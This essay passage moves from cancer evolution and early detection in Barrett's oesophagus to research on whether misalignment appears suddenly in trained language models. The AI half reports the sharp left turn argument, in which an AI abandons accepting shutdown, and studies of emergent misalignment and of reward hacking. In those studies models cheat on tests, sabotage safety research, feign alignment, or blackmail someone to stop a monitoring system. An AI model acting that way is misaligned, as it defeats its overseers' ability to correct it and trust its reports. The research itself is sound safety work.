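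Both views allow for instability followed by stability, so observing that sequence does not help to choose between them. Selection alone would produce a stable period if most large changes are harmful and a well-adapted clone has little to gain from further ones. Heng's theory is also hard to test on a single tumour, because any period fits one of its two phases, depending on whether it contains a burst. The views differ more clearly on which changes should succeed and why.

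If ordinary selection is acting on large mutations, tumours in many patients should gain and lose the same chromosome arms, and researchers should be able to trace the advantage to particular genes. If the new chromosome arrangement as a whole matters most, many different arrangements should succeed, and restoring one gene or arm should make little difference. The evidence so far favours ordinary selection in at least some cancers. Clear cell kidney cancers repeatedly lose 3p, and in Dahiya and colleagues' 2026 experiment a later gain of 5q benefited the cells. Both findings fit selection on specific large changes, although they do not rule out wider effects of the new arrangement.

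The two views also differ on the rate at which large changes arise. If there is a distinct phase of reorganisation, the rate rises and then falls. On the alternative view, the rate could stay fairly constant while only the survival of the altered cells varies. Cosenza and colleagues' 2025 work on non-cancerous cells shows that a lineage can produce large changes without entering a special phase. The same year, McPherson and colleagues found late genome doublings in ovarian cancers, which count against a single early phase of upheaval but not against recurring phases.

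A direct test would follow many lineages for many generations and sequence the cells that die out as well as those that survive. Researchers could then count the new changes at each division before selection removed most of them. Cosenza and colleagues' method comes close because it identifies abnormal cells soon after an error, but it covers only a generation or two, which is too short to show whether the error rate rises and falls over the life of a tumour.

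## What each mode means for finding cancer early

If cancers develop gradually, the number of alterations in a tissue should predict its risk of becoming cancerous. If they develop in bursts, the more useful signs are conditions that make a catastrophe likely, such as loss of TP53, and the marks a catastrophe leaves before cancer appears. Researchers can compare these predictions in Barrett's oesophagus, a precancer that doctors biopsy repeatedly over many years. Counts of small mutations overlap heavily between patients who develop cancer and those who don't, while genome doubling and loss of both copies of TP53 are rare in patients who stay free of cancer. But so few people with Barrett's oesophagus develop cancer that even these signs would cause many false alarms.

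### What to look for

Suppose a cancer needs five driver mutations, which arrive about ten years apart. A patient with four is much closer to cancer than a patient with one, so a doctor who could count the drivers could predict most cancers. Now suppose that a single catastrophic event starts the cancer, and that it happens in 1% of patients each year, whatever has happened before. A patient who has gone ten years without one still has a 1% risk in the eleventh year. Counting small mutations would not help predict the cancer, and a clear test would give little reassurance about the following year.

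Real catastrophes are more likely in some people than in others. Losing TP53 is a sign of susceptibility because it raises the chance that a catastrophe will produce a lasting clone. A patient can have the loss for years without a catastrophe. A doubled genome or the traces of a breakage-fusion-bridge cycle show that an event has already happened. Signs of susceptibility should usually appear earlier and cause more false alarms, so they are a reason to test more often. Signs of an event are a reason to look for a cancer or remove the tissue.

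A large amount of abnormal copy number can build up over many years or come from one faulty division. A test that measures only the total can therefore predict cancer without showing how the cancer develops.

### How often a test comes in time

The detectable period, *D*, is the time from when a test could first find a change to when the harm occurs. A sudden event can have a long detectable period, but it can also go undetected for years. In kidney cancer, decades often pass between the loss of 3p and diagnosis, but for much of that time the loss may be confined to a few hundred cells, which a biopsy would almost certainly miss.

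Suppose doctors test a patient every Δ years, and the detectable period, which lasts *D* years, is equally likely to begin at any point between two tests. A perfect test catches the cancer if it comes less than *D* years after the period begins, which happens with probability min(1, *D*/Δ). With tests every three years, the chance of detection is one in three if the period lasts one year, and detection is certain if it lasts four.

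Real tests miss some cases, so suppose each test finds 80% of the cases it could find. With a four-year period and tests every three years, one-third of patients have two tests during the period, because their first comes within a year of its start, and the rest have one. Two tests find 96% of cases if their errors are independent, because the chance that both miss a case is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The overall share of cases found is therefore ⅔ × 80% + ⅓ × 96%, or about 85%. The table gives the results for other intervals.

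| Detectable period | Tests every year | Every three years | Every five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 80% | 27% | 16% |
| Four years | 99.8% | 85% | 64% |

The errors may not be independent. If a test misses an altered patch of tissue because it lies outside the places where doctors take biopsies, the next test may miss it for the same reason. If the second test repeated every error, it would add nothing, and the 85% would fall to 80%.

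An average detectable period can also be misleading. Suppose half of all cancers are detectable for one year and half for seven, for an average of four. A perfect test given every three years would catch all the slow cancers but only a third of the fast ones, or two-thirds of cancers overall. Three-quarters of the cancers it caught would be slow. Surveillance therefore tends to miss the cancers that develop fastest, and studies of the cancers it finds can make the disease look slower than it is.

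### Following Barrett's oesophagus over time

In Barrett's oesophagus, the lining of the gullet is altered. Doctors examine it with an endoscope, a camera on a flexible tube, and take biopsies. They check these under a microscope for dysplasia, meaning abnormal-looking cells, and grade it as low or high. They can destroy or cut out dysplastic tissue before it becomes an invasive cancer, oesophageal adenocarcinoma. Early treatment matters because fewer than one in five patients with this cancer survive for five years.

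In *Temporal and spatial evolution of somatic chromosomal alterations* (2013), Li, Galipeau and colleagues measured copy number in repeated biopsies from 248 patients in Seattle. Over about 1,700 patient-years of follow-up, 79 developed cancer. The chromosomes stayed largely stable in the other 169, but in those who developed cancer they became unstable in the four years or so before diagnosis, and genome doubling followed.

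A four-year warning would suit tests every three years, but the four-year figure describes a pattern across a group of patients, and some must have had less warning. The order of events also fits neither mode perfectly, because the genome doubled suddenly but chromosome gains and losses had begun to accumulate before that.

### Counting small mutations

The later *Somatic whole genome dynamics of precancer in Barrett’s esophagus reveals features associated* (Paulson, Galipeau and colleagues, 2022) tests the gradual prediction more directly. The researchers chose 40 patients from the Seattle group who had progressed to cancer and 40 who had not, despite a median follow-up of 17.5 years. None had received endoscopic treatment, which might have prevented a cancer that would otherwise have developed. The researchers sequenced the whole genome of two biopsies from each of two visits per patient,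 about three years apart on average. For 38 of the 40 progressors, doctors found the cancer at the second visit.

Biopsies from progressors had a median of 5.21 small mutations per million letters of DNA, compared with 3.56 in non-progressors. The difference was statistically significant, but the ranges overlapped too much for the count to separate the groups. Progressors gained about 947 mutations a year per biopsy between visits (95% confidence interval 128 to 1,766), while non-progressors showed no significant change. An increase between visits might therefore be more informative than a single count, although the uncertainty is large.

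Counting only mutations in cancer genes did not solve the problem. Of 127 genes associated with this cancer, progressors had mutations in a median of nine and non-progressors in five, again with heavy overlap. For 109 of the genes, mutations were about equally common in the two groups. Nearly all the genes that showed signs of positive selection did so in both groups. Some mutations may help cells survive acid and heal wounds without bringing them closer to cancer, so mutations in a gene that drives tumours can be a poor warning sign in the tissue the tumours grow from.

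### Counting chromosome changes

The amount of chromosomal change predicts cancer better. Killcoyne, Gregson and colleagues (2020), in *Genomic copy number predicts esophageal cancer years before transformation*, sequenced 777 samples from 88 patients in the east of England, collected over up to 15 years. They had recruited 45 patients who had progressed and 45 who had not, but two non-progressors later left the study. The sequencing covered each letter of DNA 0.4 times on average, which is cheap but enough to measure copy number in stretches of five million letters.

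The researchers trained a statistical model on these measurements to estimate how likely a sample was to come from a patient who progressed. To test it, they predicted each patient's outcome with a model trained only on the others. It classified 72% of samples from progressors and 18% of those from non-progressors as high risk.

Copy number was often abnormal before the tissue looked abnormal. Among samples without dysplasia, the model classed 104 of 172 from progressors as high risk, and 224 of 346 from non-progressors as low risk. Of 16 endoscopies performed at least eight years before progression, eight had a high-risk sample. Of 23 performed in the last one to two years before progression, 18 did. With only 16 endoscopies in the earlier group, its true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 75%.

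The eight-year figure is compatible with the four-year window in Seattle because the studies measured different things. Killcoyne and colleagues counted high-grade dysplasia as progression and used a model to look for any pattern that distinguished progressors. Li and colleagues described when chromosomal change increased. A patient could have a recognisable pattern for years before that increase.

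In a separate group of 76 patients, Killcoyne and colleagues' model classed 77% of samples from progressors as high risk, but only 55% of samples from non-progressors as low risk. The model was less accurate on the Seattle data, partly because Seattle had used arrays instead of sequencing.

This result fits both modes. The gradual model predicts it, because more accumulated chromosomal change means more risk, but a burst several years before cancer would also leave a high total. To tell the modes apart, researchers have to look at which alterations come early and which come late.

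### The route through a doubled genome

In the traditional account of this cancer, a cell in Barrett's tissue first loses the tumour suppressor CDKN2A, and its descendants later lose TP53 and then gain abnormal chromosomes. *Paired exome analysis of Barrett's esophagus and adenocarcinoma* (Stachler, Taylor-Weiner and colleagues, 2015) tested this order by sequencing the protein-coding DNA of a cancer and a piece of Barrett's tissue from each of 25 patients.

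In 11 patients, the two samples shared no mutations, so the Barrett's tissue did not come from the lineage that became the cancer. Only two of the other 14 pairs clearly followed the traditional order. In seven of the 14, the cancer and the Barrett's tissue shared a TP53 mutation but no CDKN2A alteration. Some tissue without dysplasia also had TP53 mutations. In three of the four most distantly related pairs, the few shared mutations included one in TP53, and all three cancers had doubled their genomes.

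The researchers then analysed sequences from 144 cancers and found genome doubling in 62.5%. They proposed a more direct route in which a cell with a TP53 mutation doubles its genome and then gains many extra copies of growth-promoting genes. This route may have fewer intermediate stages for a pathologist to find. Loss of CDKN2A would also be a poor warning sign. In Seattle, non-progressors had altered CDKN2A more often than progressors.

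The average number of alterations in the 25 pairs also depended on the type of alteration.

| Alteration | Barrett's tissue without dysplasia | With dysplasia | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small mutations per million letters | 2.8 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| Local deletions per sample | 10.4 | 20.7 | 40.2 |
| Amplifications per sample | 0.4 | 0.9 | 8.4 |

Small mutations stopped increasing before cancer, deletions roughly doubled at each stage, and amplifications were rare until cancer, when they became much more common. A count of small mutations would therefore miss the step to cancer, while amplifications would identify it but probably give little advance warning. These figures are averages for stages seen under the microscope and don't measure time, and the samples with and without dysplasia came from different patients.

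The multi-region genome study *Transformation of Dysplasia in Barrett's Esophagus* supports the idea of sudden steps because it found episodic copy-number change in dysplastic tissue, including genome doubling and chromothripsis before cancer. But Stachler and colleagues started with patients who already had cancer, so their work cannot show how many people with a TP53 mutation or a doubled genome never develop it.

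### Signs in patients who did and did not progress

Data from the 80 patients in Seattle allow that comparison. The table shows how many patients had each sign in at least one of the four biopsies that Paulson and colleagues analysed.

| Sign | Type | Progressors | Non-progressors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any TP53 alteration | Susceptibility | 36 of 40 | 9 of 40 |
| Loss of both copies of TP53 | Susceptibility | 30 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
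| Genome doubling | Event | 14 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Breakage-fusion-bridge cycles | Event | 13 of 40 | 1 of 40 |

An altered TP53 gene is a much weaker sign of future cancer when the cell still has a working copy. The nine non-progressors with an alteration stayed free of cancer for an average of 4.9 years after it was found. Most of them had it in only one copy of the gene and in only one biopsy. In progressors, it had usually spread to several biopsies.

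The signs of an event were at least as common in non-progressors as the loss of both copies of TP53, but they appeared in fewer than half as many progressors. Every biopsy with genome doubling or a breakage-fusion-bridge cycle also had a TP53 alteration, which had usually come first. Once the researchers accounted for TP53, none of the complex rearrangements distinguished progressors from non-progressors. So in this study, finding an event added little to finding the TP53 alteration that made it likely. But only 14 cases had genome doubling, so the study could have missed a moderate added risk.

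Paulson and colleagues looked for chromothripsis in Barrett's oesophagus but did not list it among the rearrangements more common in patients who progressed to cancer. The evidence that catastrophic genome changes warn of cancer in this condition is therefore mainly about genome doubling and broken chromosome bridges.

The susceptibility sign, a TP53 alteration, also appeared earlier than genome doubling. At least 25 of the 40 progressors already had the alteration at the first visit, compared with seven who had doubled genomes. The other seven doublings appeared only in biopsies from the visit when doctors found the cancer. The researchers report a mean lead time of about two years for doubling. If doubling were detectable for two years in every patient, a perfect test every three years would find it in time in two-thirds of them.

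The observed lead time is a rough guide because it depends on when the researchers had samples. A clone found at the first visit may have been there for years, in which case the true lead time was longer. But genome doubling found only at diagnosis may have happened just before the cancer, and leaving those cases out of an average makes the typical lead time look longer than it was.

The biopsies may also have missed doubled cells, which could explain part of why genome doubling was much less common in the Seattle progressors (35%) than in the 144 cancers. Paulson and colleagues sampled Barrett's tissue around small, early cancers, and doubled cells may have been in the tumour itself or in patches nobody sampled. Of the 40 progressors, 29 had at least one biopsy with normal TP53, and these biopsies had no more mutations or chromosome changes than similar ones from non-progressors.

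The signs can be confined to a small area. In one patient studied by Stachler and colleagues, a cancer and the high-grade dysplasia beside it both had many extra copies of the growth-promoting gene KRAS, with more than 25 in the cancer. Dysplasia further away lacked the extra copies, so a biopsy there would have missed them. Taking several biopsies at each visit reduces this risk more reliably than repeating one biopsy at the same place.

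Testing for TP53 alterations alone would miss some patients at risk. Four progressors had no TP53 alteration in any biopsy, but all four had extra copies of a region of chromosome 18 that contains the gene GATA6. A model that combined this gain with TP53 and one other gene correctly classified 38 of the 40 progressors and 38 of the 40 non-progressors. On patients left out of the fitting, its average accuracy fell to 89% for progressors and 94% for non-progressors. The researchers chose the three markers from the same 80 patients, so the model still needs testing in an independent group.

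Such tests are becoming harder to do because British doctors have routinely treated low-grade dysplasia since 2014. Researchers can no longer follow many of these patients to see whether they would have developed cancer. Some support comes from the oesophagus's ordinary lining, where precancerous patches can lead to a different type of cancer. Genome doubling is also more common in the patches that progress there.

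### False alarms

Many people with altered tissue never develop cancer. *Extrachromosomal DNA in the cancerous transformation of Barrett's oesophagus* reports that around 1.6% of the US population has Barrett's oesophagus, which would be 16,000 people in a million. Killcoyne and colleagues cite an annual cancer risk of about 0.3%, so about 48 of those 16,000 would develop cancer in a year. *Within‐patient phylogenetic reconstruction reveals early events in Barrett's Esophagus* reports that only about 5% of people with the condition ever develop cancer.

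This imbalance does not appear in the Seattle comparison because half of its patients had progressed. At a risk of 0.3% a year, about 300 of 10,000 ordinary patients would develop cancer in ten years. The next table applies the Seattle rates to these 300 people and the other 9,700.

| Sign | Future cancers flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any TP53 alteration | 270 | 2,183 | 11% |
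| Loss of both copies of TP53 | 225 | 243 | 48% |
| Genome doubling | 105 | 243 | 30% |

In the Seattle group, 14 of the 15 patients with doubled genomes progressed. In an ordinary group, fewer than one in three patients with doubled genomes would progress within ten years, even if doubling were just as rare among non-progressors. A doubled genome is strong evidence that a catastrophe has happened, but it is not a diagnosis of cancer.

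These figures are very uncertain. The false-alarm rates in the last two rows are based on one non-progressor in 40, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 13%. At 13%, only about 15% of the alarms for loss of both copies of TP53 would be correct. An early test would also flag fewer future cancers than the table shows, because the table includes signs that appeared only when doctors found the cancer.

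Another bias could make the false alarms look too common. Paulson and colleagues chose non-progressors who started with about as much total chromosomal change as the progressors. Ordinary patients with stable disease probably have fewer altered chromosomes, and may also have fewer of these signs.

The one non-progressor who had lost both copies of TP53 also shows how hard it can be to define a false alarm. This patient had high-grade dysplasia and died of another cause 2.8 years after the second visit. The researchers think cancer would probably have developed with more time. The TP53 loss may have been an accurate sign that the tissue was progressing towards cancer, but treatment would not have prevented a cancer in this patient's lifetime.

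Some apparent signs of catastrophe are too common to be useful. All 80 patients had rearrangements in WWOX and FHIT, two genes in regions of the genome that break easily. Many of these rearrangements were dense clusters of small deletions. A test that looked only for clustered breakpoints might mistake them for a sign of danger. Single mutations are no more reliable. Killcoyne and Fitzgerald (2020) note in *Practical early cancer detection* that mutations that predispose a person to cancer also occur in normal tissue.

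Testing more often catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. If a test wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients each time, and its errors are independent, ten yearly tests would flag about 40% of them at least once. Errors that come from a stable feature of the tissue would instead flag the same people repeatedly, so the number of people flagged would rise more slowly.

Killcoyne and colleagues estimated how treatment would have changed if doctors had used their model at each patient's second endoscopy. Doctors would have treated 19 of 35 progressors earlier. They would also have treated seven of about 40 non-progressors, possibly without need, and examined 21 others less often. If the same proportions held among 10,000 ordinary patients, doctors would give earlier treatment to about 160 of the 300 who would develop cancer, treat about 1,700 others, possibly without need, and examine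 about 5,000 less often. Some of the patients counted as treated without need may still progress, because two of the non-progressors had high-risk results in every sample and their follow-up was continuing.

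## Whether misalignment in trained models appears suddenly

Misalignment can appear within a small part of a training run, but researchers have not shown that it usually does, or that a sudden change in the weights causes it. One influential prediction is that alignment will fail abruptly when an AI system's abilities improve sharply. Most experiments test something narrower, such as when a model trained on a harmful task begins to misbehave more broadly, and the results vary with the training data and the model. Some apparent jumps come from how researchers score a model's answers, and averaging several training runs may hide some real ones.

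### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares predicted that at some point an AI system will start to perform well in fields far outside its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, but that its alignment will not carry over. He called this a "sharp left turn".

His argument starts from a difference between abilities and aims. Many different tasks reward the same general skills, such as forming accurate beliefs, so training on almost any of them improves those skills. Nothing comparable moves a system's aims towards the ones its developers want, because accurate beliefs are useful for any aim. A system that reasons well can also work out that being shut down would stop it from achieving most aims. It would then have a reason to abandon its trained habit of accepting shutdown just as it became able to avoid shutdown.

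Soares imagines a company that trains an AI in video games. The AI learns to pursue the goals its operators describe, to let certain characters remove it from the game, and to leave most of the game's resources alone. It passes every test. Then its abilities extend far beyond the games. It keeps the reasoning skills it gained in training, but that training no longer makes it accept shutdown.

In this account, the AI's aims may never have matched the company's, but the difference had no visible consequences while the AI was weak. When its ability suddenly increases, the misconduct and harm appear suddenly too. Soares also expects the increase to break some constraints that had really worked until then.

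He supports the prediction with the example of human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, but it gave them hunger and sexual desire, not a wish to spread their genes. When their human descendants became able to reason about reproduction, they invented contraception.

The prediction is hard to test in advance. Soares expects AI systems to do better on many alignment tests before the turn, so he would not count good results as evidence against it. He acknowledges that this is inconvenient, because sceptics may stay sceptical until it is too late. He says a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so could systems passing certain levels of ability without a turn, but he does not specify those levels.

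### Whether evolution is a guide

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argued that humans pulled ahead of other animals for a reason that does not apply to AI. Other animals pass on their genes, but nearly all of what they learn during their lives is lost when they die. Human culture let people pass on some of what they had learned.

Pope estimates that if a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. Even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it advances roughly 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. AI developers can't get a similar speedup by preserving learning that was previously discarded, because most of the computing power already goes into training one large model, whose weights keep what it learns.

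He also rejects the contraception analogy. Each person learns afresh from their own surroundings, so the difference between how ancient and modern humans behave is like the difference between two training runs. It does not show how a single trained model will behave when its circumstances change.

Pope thought rapid progress could come from AI systems that help with AI research or seek out their own training data, but he expected both to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture and easier to study as they developed. He also expected alignment methods to keep working through such progress. As evidence, he listed eight of these methods and eleven recent technical advances, and said he expected no catastrophic conflict between any method and any advance.

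*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that Pope goes too far in dismissing evolution altogether. It argues that almost no historical comparison would count as evidence if we excluded every past case whose cause is understood and does not apply directly to AI. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the dispute, also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. It traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much AI systems will act on their own and how closely people will supervise them. Its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

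Pope's argument weakens the evolutionary evidence for a sudden leap, but it does not address the claim that training shapes general skills more reliably than aims, because that claim does not depend on evolution. His list of compatible methods does not settle the question either. The advances on it were mostly improvements in efficiency and training, while Soares is concerned with a system that begins to reason about its own situation in a new way.

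### How a measure can create a jump

Researchers have to check that an apparent jump does not come from their scoring before they ask whether a model changed suddenly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument in 2023 about abilities that seemed to appear abruptly in larger models. Suppose a task requires 50 correct tokens (words or parts of words) in a row, and each token has the same probability *p* of being correct, regardless of the tokens before it. The chance of completing the task is then *p*⁵⁰.

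| Accuracy per token | Chance of 50 correct tokens in a row |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 93% | 2.7% |
| 96% | 13% |
| 99% | 61% |

The accuracy of each token rises in equal steps of three percentage points, but most of the improvement in the success rate comes in the last step. A researcher who recorded only completed tasks would miss the steady progress and see a sudden new ability.

The jump can still matter in practice. If a program works only when every token is correct, its usefulness rises abruptly. The smooth measure shows only that the change inside the model need not have been as abrupt.

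Later work has applied the argument to misalignment, where it is harder to resolve. Researchers usually ask another language model to score each answer, then count the answers that fall below some cut-off. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, point out that nobody has a smooth, well-calibrated measure of alignment to use instead. In their experiments, they counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

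A cut-off of this kind can produce a jump by itself. Suppose a model's alignment scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, and training steadily lowers the average. When the average is 75, only about 0.1% of answers fall below 30. At 60 the share is 2%, at 45 it is 16%, and at 30 it is half. The misalignment rate therefore stays close to zero for much of the steady decline and then climbs steeply.

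*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways, and that a low overall rate can hide a large shift in one kind of behaviour. A flat line on a graph of total misalignment is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed. According to the same paper, a wrong answer may reflect lost knowledge rather than a change in the model's disposition.

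### Broad misconduct from narrow training

The main experimental evidence on timing comes from emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write code with security flaws that it did not disclose. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes expressed a wish to take over the world. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not show this effect.

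Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the misalignment rate in the original study depended on the questions. It was about 20% on eight questions that the researchers had selected for their interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein wrote a broader test of 240 unfinished sentences, including one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. A model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the same model trained instead on insecure code described tracking the person down and shooting them.

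They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but it was inconsistent in other models. They trained 12 models with publicly downloadable weights twice each, using different random starting conditions. Only two became misaligned in both runs, and three more did in one run. The two consistent cases were among the largest models, with more than 200 billion weights each. If a small model shows no sudden onset of misalignment, the reason may therefore be only that it is not very susceptible.

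Comparing finished models shows that the training changed them, but not when. Betley and colleagues drew an analogy with grokking, in which a model's performance on new examples improves abruptly long after it has learned its training examples. Researchers have to examine checkpoints from partway through training to test that analogy.

### A turn in the weights

In 2025, Turner and colleagues looked for a sudden internal change by making the fine-tuning as simple as possible. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small added set. In the smallest version, rank one, the addition to a table of weights is the product of two lists of numbers, A and B. A determines how strongly the addition responds to an input, and B determines the direction in which it pushes the output. A table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns has 25 million weights, while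 the two lists together have only 10,000 numbers.

Because B always pushes in one direction, researchers can follow how that direction changes. Rao and colleagues describe the measure. Let *v*ₜ be one of the lists at training step *t*. The researchers subtract *v*ₜ from the versions five steps earlier and five steps later, then calculate the cosine of the angle between the two differences:

cos(*v*ₜ₋₅ − *v*ₜ, *v*ₜ₊₅ − *v*ₜ)

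If the list is changing in a straight line, the earlier and later versions lie on opposite sides of the current one and the result is −1. A right-angle turn gives 0, and a complete reversal gives +1. A spike therefore means that training has started to change the list in a new direction, but it does not show what the model has learned. When the list is barely changing, random noise can look like a turn, so researchers must exclude the smallest changes.

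According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), a theoretical paper, Turner and colleagues found that models from several families and of different sizes learned the direction for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. They reported a change in both the added weights and the models' behaviour, and called it a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing.

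In 2025, Arnold and Lörch distinguished the change in a model's behaviour from the changes that training makes to its weights. They found that the size of the gradient, a common internal measure of how strongly the current examples push the weights to change, peaked before the model's behaviour changed. They also divided the change in the model's answers into parts, such as style and alignment. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's summary, alignment accounted for only a small part of the total change and deteriorated last. A researcher who saw an abrupt change in the answers as a whole could therefore mistake a change of style for the onset of misalignment.

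A later attempt to reproduce the internal transition had mixed results, so *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* overstates the evidence when it calls phase transitions in this kind of fine-tuning an established phenomenon.

### An attempt to reproduce it

Rao and colleagues used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, and a dataset of risky financial advice from the earlier work. They wrote a safe answer to each question, giving 6,000 pairs of risky and safe answers. They then trained the model on risky, safe and then risky advice, and in other runs on safe, risky and then safe advice. At intervals they asked it eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and measured the share of misaligned answers.

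Training on risky advice quickly made the model misaligned, as in the earlier studies. Training on safe advice then appeared to reverse the misalignment after only 40 examples, and further risky advice did not bring it back. The apparent speed and permanence of this reversal were largely due to answer length, because the safe answers in the training data were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the model could become misaligned again.

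The internal measure was less consistent. In the rank-one version, it spiked at about step 200 of the first round of risky advice but showed no similar spike in later rounds. In those rounds, the direction of change swung back and forth whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The researchers also found no link between the first-round spike and the onset of misaligned answers.

As the paper describes it, that last comparison matches the spike in the rank-one version with misalignment rates from a larger version of rank 32. The two versions could have become misaligned at different times. To test the link properly, researchers would need to measure the weights and the behaviour in the same run, and repeat the run several times.

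*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) gives further evidence that the form of the training data matters. Rewriting requests for advice as coding tasks, or coding tasks as requests for advice, sharply reduced misalignment rates even though the harmful content stayed the same. The paper also tested whether different kinds of harmful training produce the same internal direction. It used two models that started from the same original, one trained on insecure code and the other on bad medical advice. Removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model made the medical model more misaligned, whereas removing its own direction made it less misaligned. A sudden turn towards one such direction may therefore be weak evidence about misalignment from other training data.

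### When misaligned behaviour begins

Schreiber and Goldstein tested behaviour about eight times during each run, rather than looking for a turn in the weights, and compared it with the model's progress on its training task. To allow for damage that any fine-tuning might cause, they measured the difference in alignment between a model trained on insecure code and the same model trained on secure code.

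In the seven runs of open models that ended in misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task at the last checkpoint that showed no significant difference. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, the difference stayed near zero until step 8 of 40, when the model had already learned 93% of the task, and then grew sharply. The difference therefore appeared late in learning the task, but not necessarily late in the run.

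Most of these dates do not show how abrupt the change was. If the difference grows by 0.05 points a step and the test can reliably detect only differences of at least one point, the last apparently safe checkpoint will be at about step 20, even though the difference grows at the same rate throughout. The curve for DeepSeek-V3.1 is better evidence of a rapid change than the date alone, but its checkpoints were several steps apart. Schreiber and Goldstein found that they classified the same models as misaligned whether they used an average score or a count of misaligned answers, so a cut-off of the kind described above does not explain that classification.

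The timing was very different for medical advice. All 12 models trained on reckless advice became misaligned by the same test, on average at 38.6% progress. None could retain 90% of the medical task without becoming misaligned. This is probably because reckless medical advice is close to the harmful conduct that the test measures, whereas insecure code is not. Some of the early misalignment in the medical models may just be the task they were trained to do.

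*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that models generally finish learning the task before they become misaligned. The researchers compared broad alignment with training loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts its training examples. None of the learning schedules they tried produced strong runs with better alignment at a similar or lower loss. This does not directly contradict the finding about insecure code. A model that already produces insecure code nearly every time can still lower its loss by becoming more confident or copying the examples more closely, and misalignment could grow during that period.

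They also found that the model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores on particular questions afterwards. Even if the misconduct appears suddenly, the model may be susceptible to it beforehand.

### Whether the results conflict

The fine-tuning studies differ in their models, training data and measures, so they disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

| Study | Models | Training data | Measure | Result |
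|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | Several families and sizes | Narrow harmful tasks | Direction of the added weights, and behaviour | Transition within a narrow window |
| Arnold and Lörch | Fine-tuned language models | Narrow harmful tasks | Gradient size and parts of behaviour | Behaviour changes after the gradient peaks |
| Rao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | Risky and safe financial advice in turn | Direction of the added weights, and misaligned answers | Rapid misalignment, no reproducible internal transition |
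| Schreiber and Goldstein | GPT-4o and 12 open models | Insecure code, medical advice | Alignment compared with a control model | Onset usually late for code, early for medicine |

Turner and colleagues examined what happens when an aligned model first learns from harmful data. Rao and colleagues' experiment is comparable only in its first round of risky advice, where they also saw a spike in the weights. The spike did not appear in later rounds, so the measure is not a general sign of a change in alignment, but the first transition may still have been real. The disagreement is over whether the weights turn at the same time as misalignment begins, and one model is not enough to settle it.

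Step counts are also a poor basis for comparison, because each step in the insecure-code study used 128 examples, while the figures for the financial-advice study imply eight. Step 8 in the first study therefore comes after about as many examples as step 128 in the second. Checkpoints roughly every 700 examples, as in the insecure-code study, would miss a transition and recovery that checkpoints every 40 examples could show. Intermediate clones can be missing from a tumour sample in a similar way, but a developer can repeat the training and save more checkpoints.

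### Misalignment after learned cheating

The fine-tuning experiments train a model on examples of bad conduct. In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own attempts, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The model may learn to exploit a flaw in the scoring without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to reward hack on coding tasks became misaligned more broadly, and that some sabotaged safety research or pretended to be aligned.

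In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) built their own version of the experiment with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tracked the results during training. They gave 103 coding problems incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. The instructions included hints about ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests could run. Each training run lasted only 24 steps.

The misalignment score was the average of ten scores. Eight came from conversations in which another model tried to draw out different kinds of bad conduct. The other two came from scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system, or invent a legal violation by a colleague to gain influence. Misalignment rose as the models began to cheat, and by the end they cheated nearly every time. Models that never learned to cheat showed no such rise.

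The curves show that the two changes happened at around the same time, but not how abrupt either was in a single model. Jose and Stastny averaged several runs, and averaging can make sudden changes look gradual. Suppose five models each go from never cheating to always cheating in a single step, at steps 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18. Their average cheating rate rises from zero to 100% over 12 steps, although each model changed suddenly. All-or-nothing scores can have the opposite effect, making gradual change look sudden.

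When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case, it still learned to cheat, but its broader misalignment stayed close to that of models that had not learned to cheat. Anthropic had found the same. In another replication, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from such instructions, so whether they help may depend on the model or the setting.

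Jose and Stastny then tried to give the model the same belief before reinforcement learning began. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model afterwards expressed that view, even when challenged, but its stated views poorly predicted the effects of reinforcement learning. It learned to cheat faster and became more misaligned, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents.

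### A rise that a before-and-after test would miss

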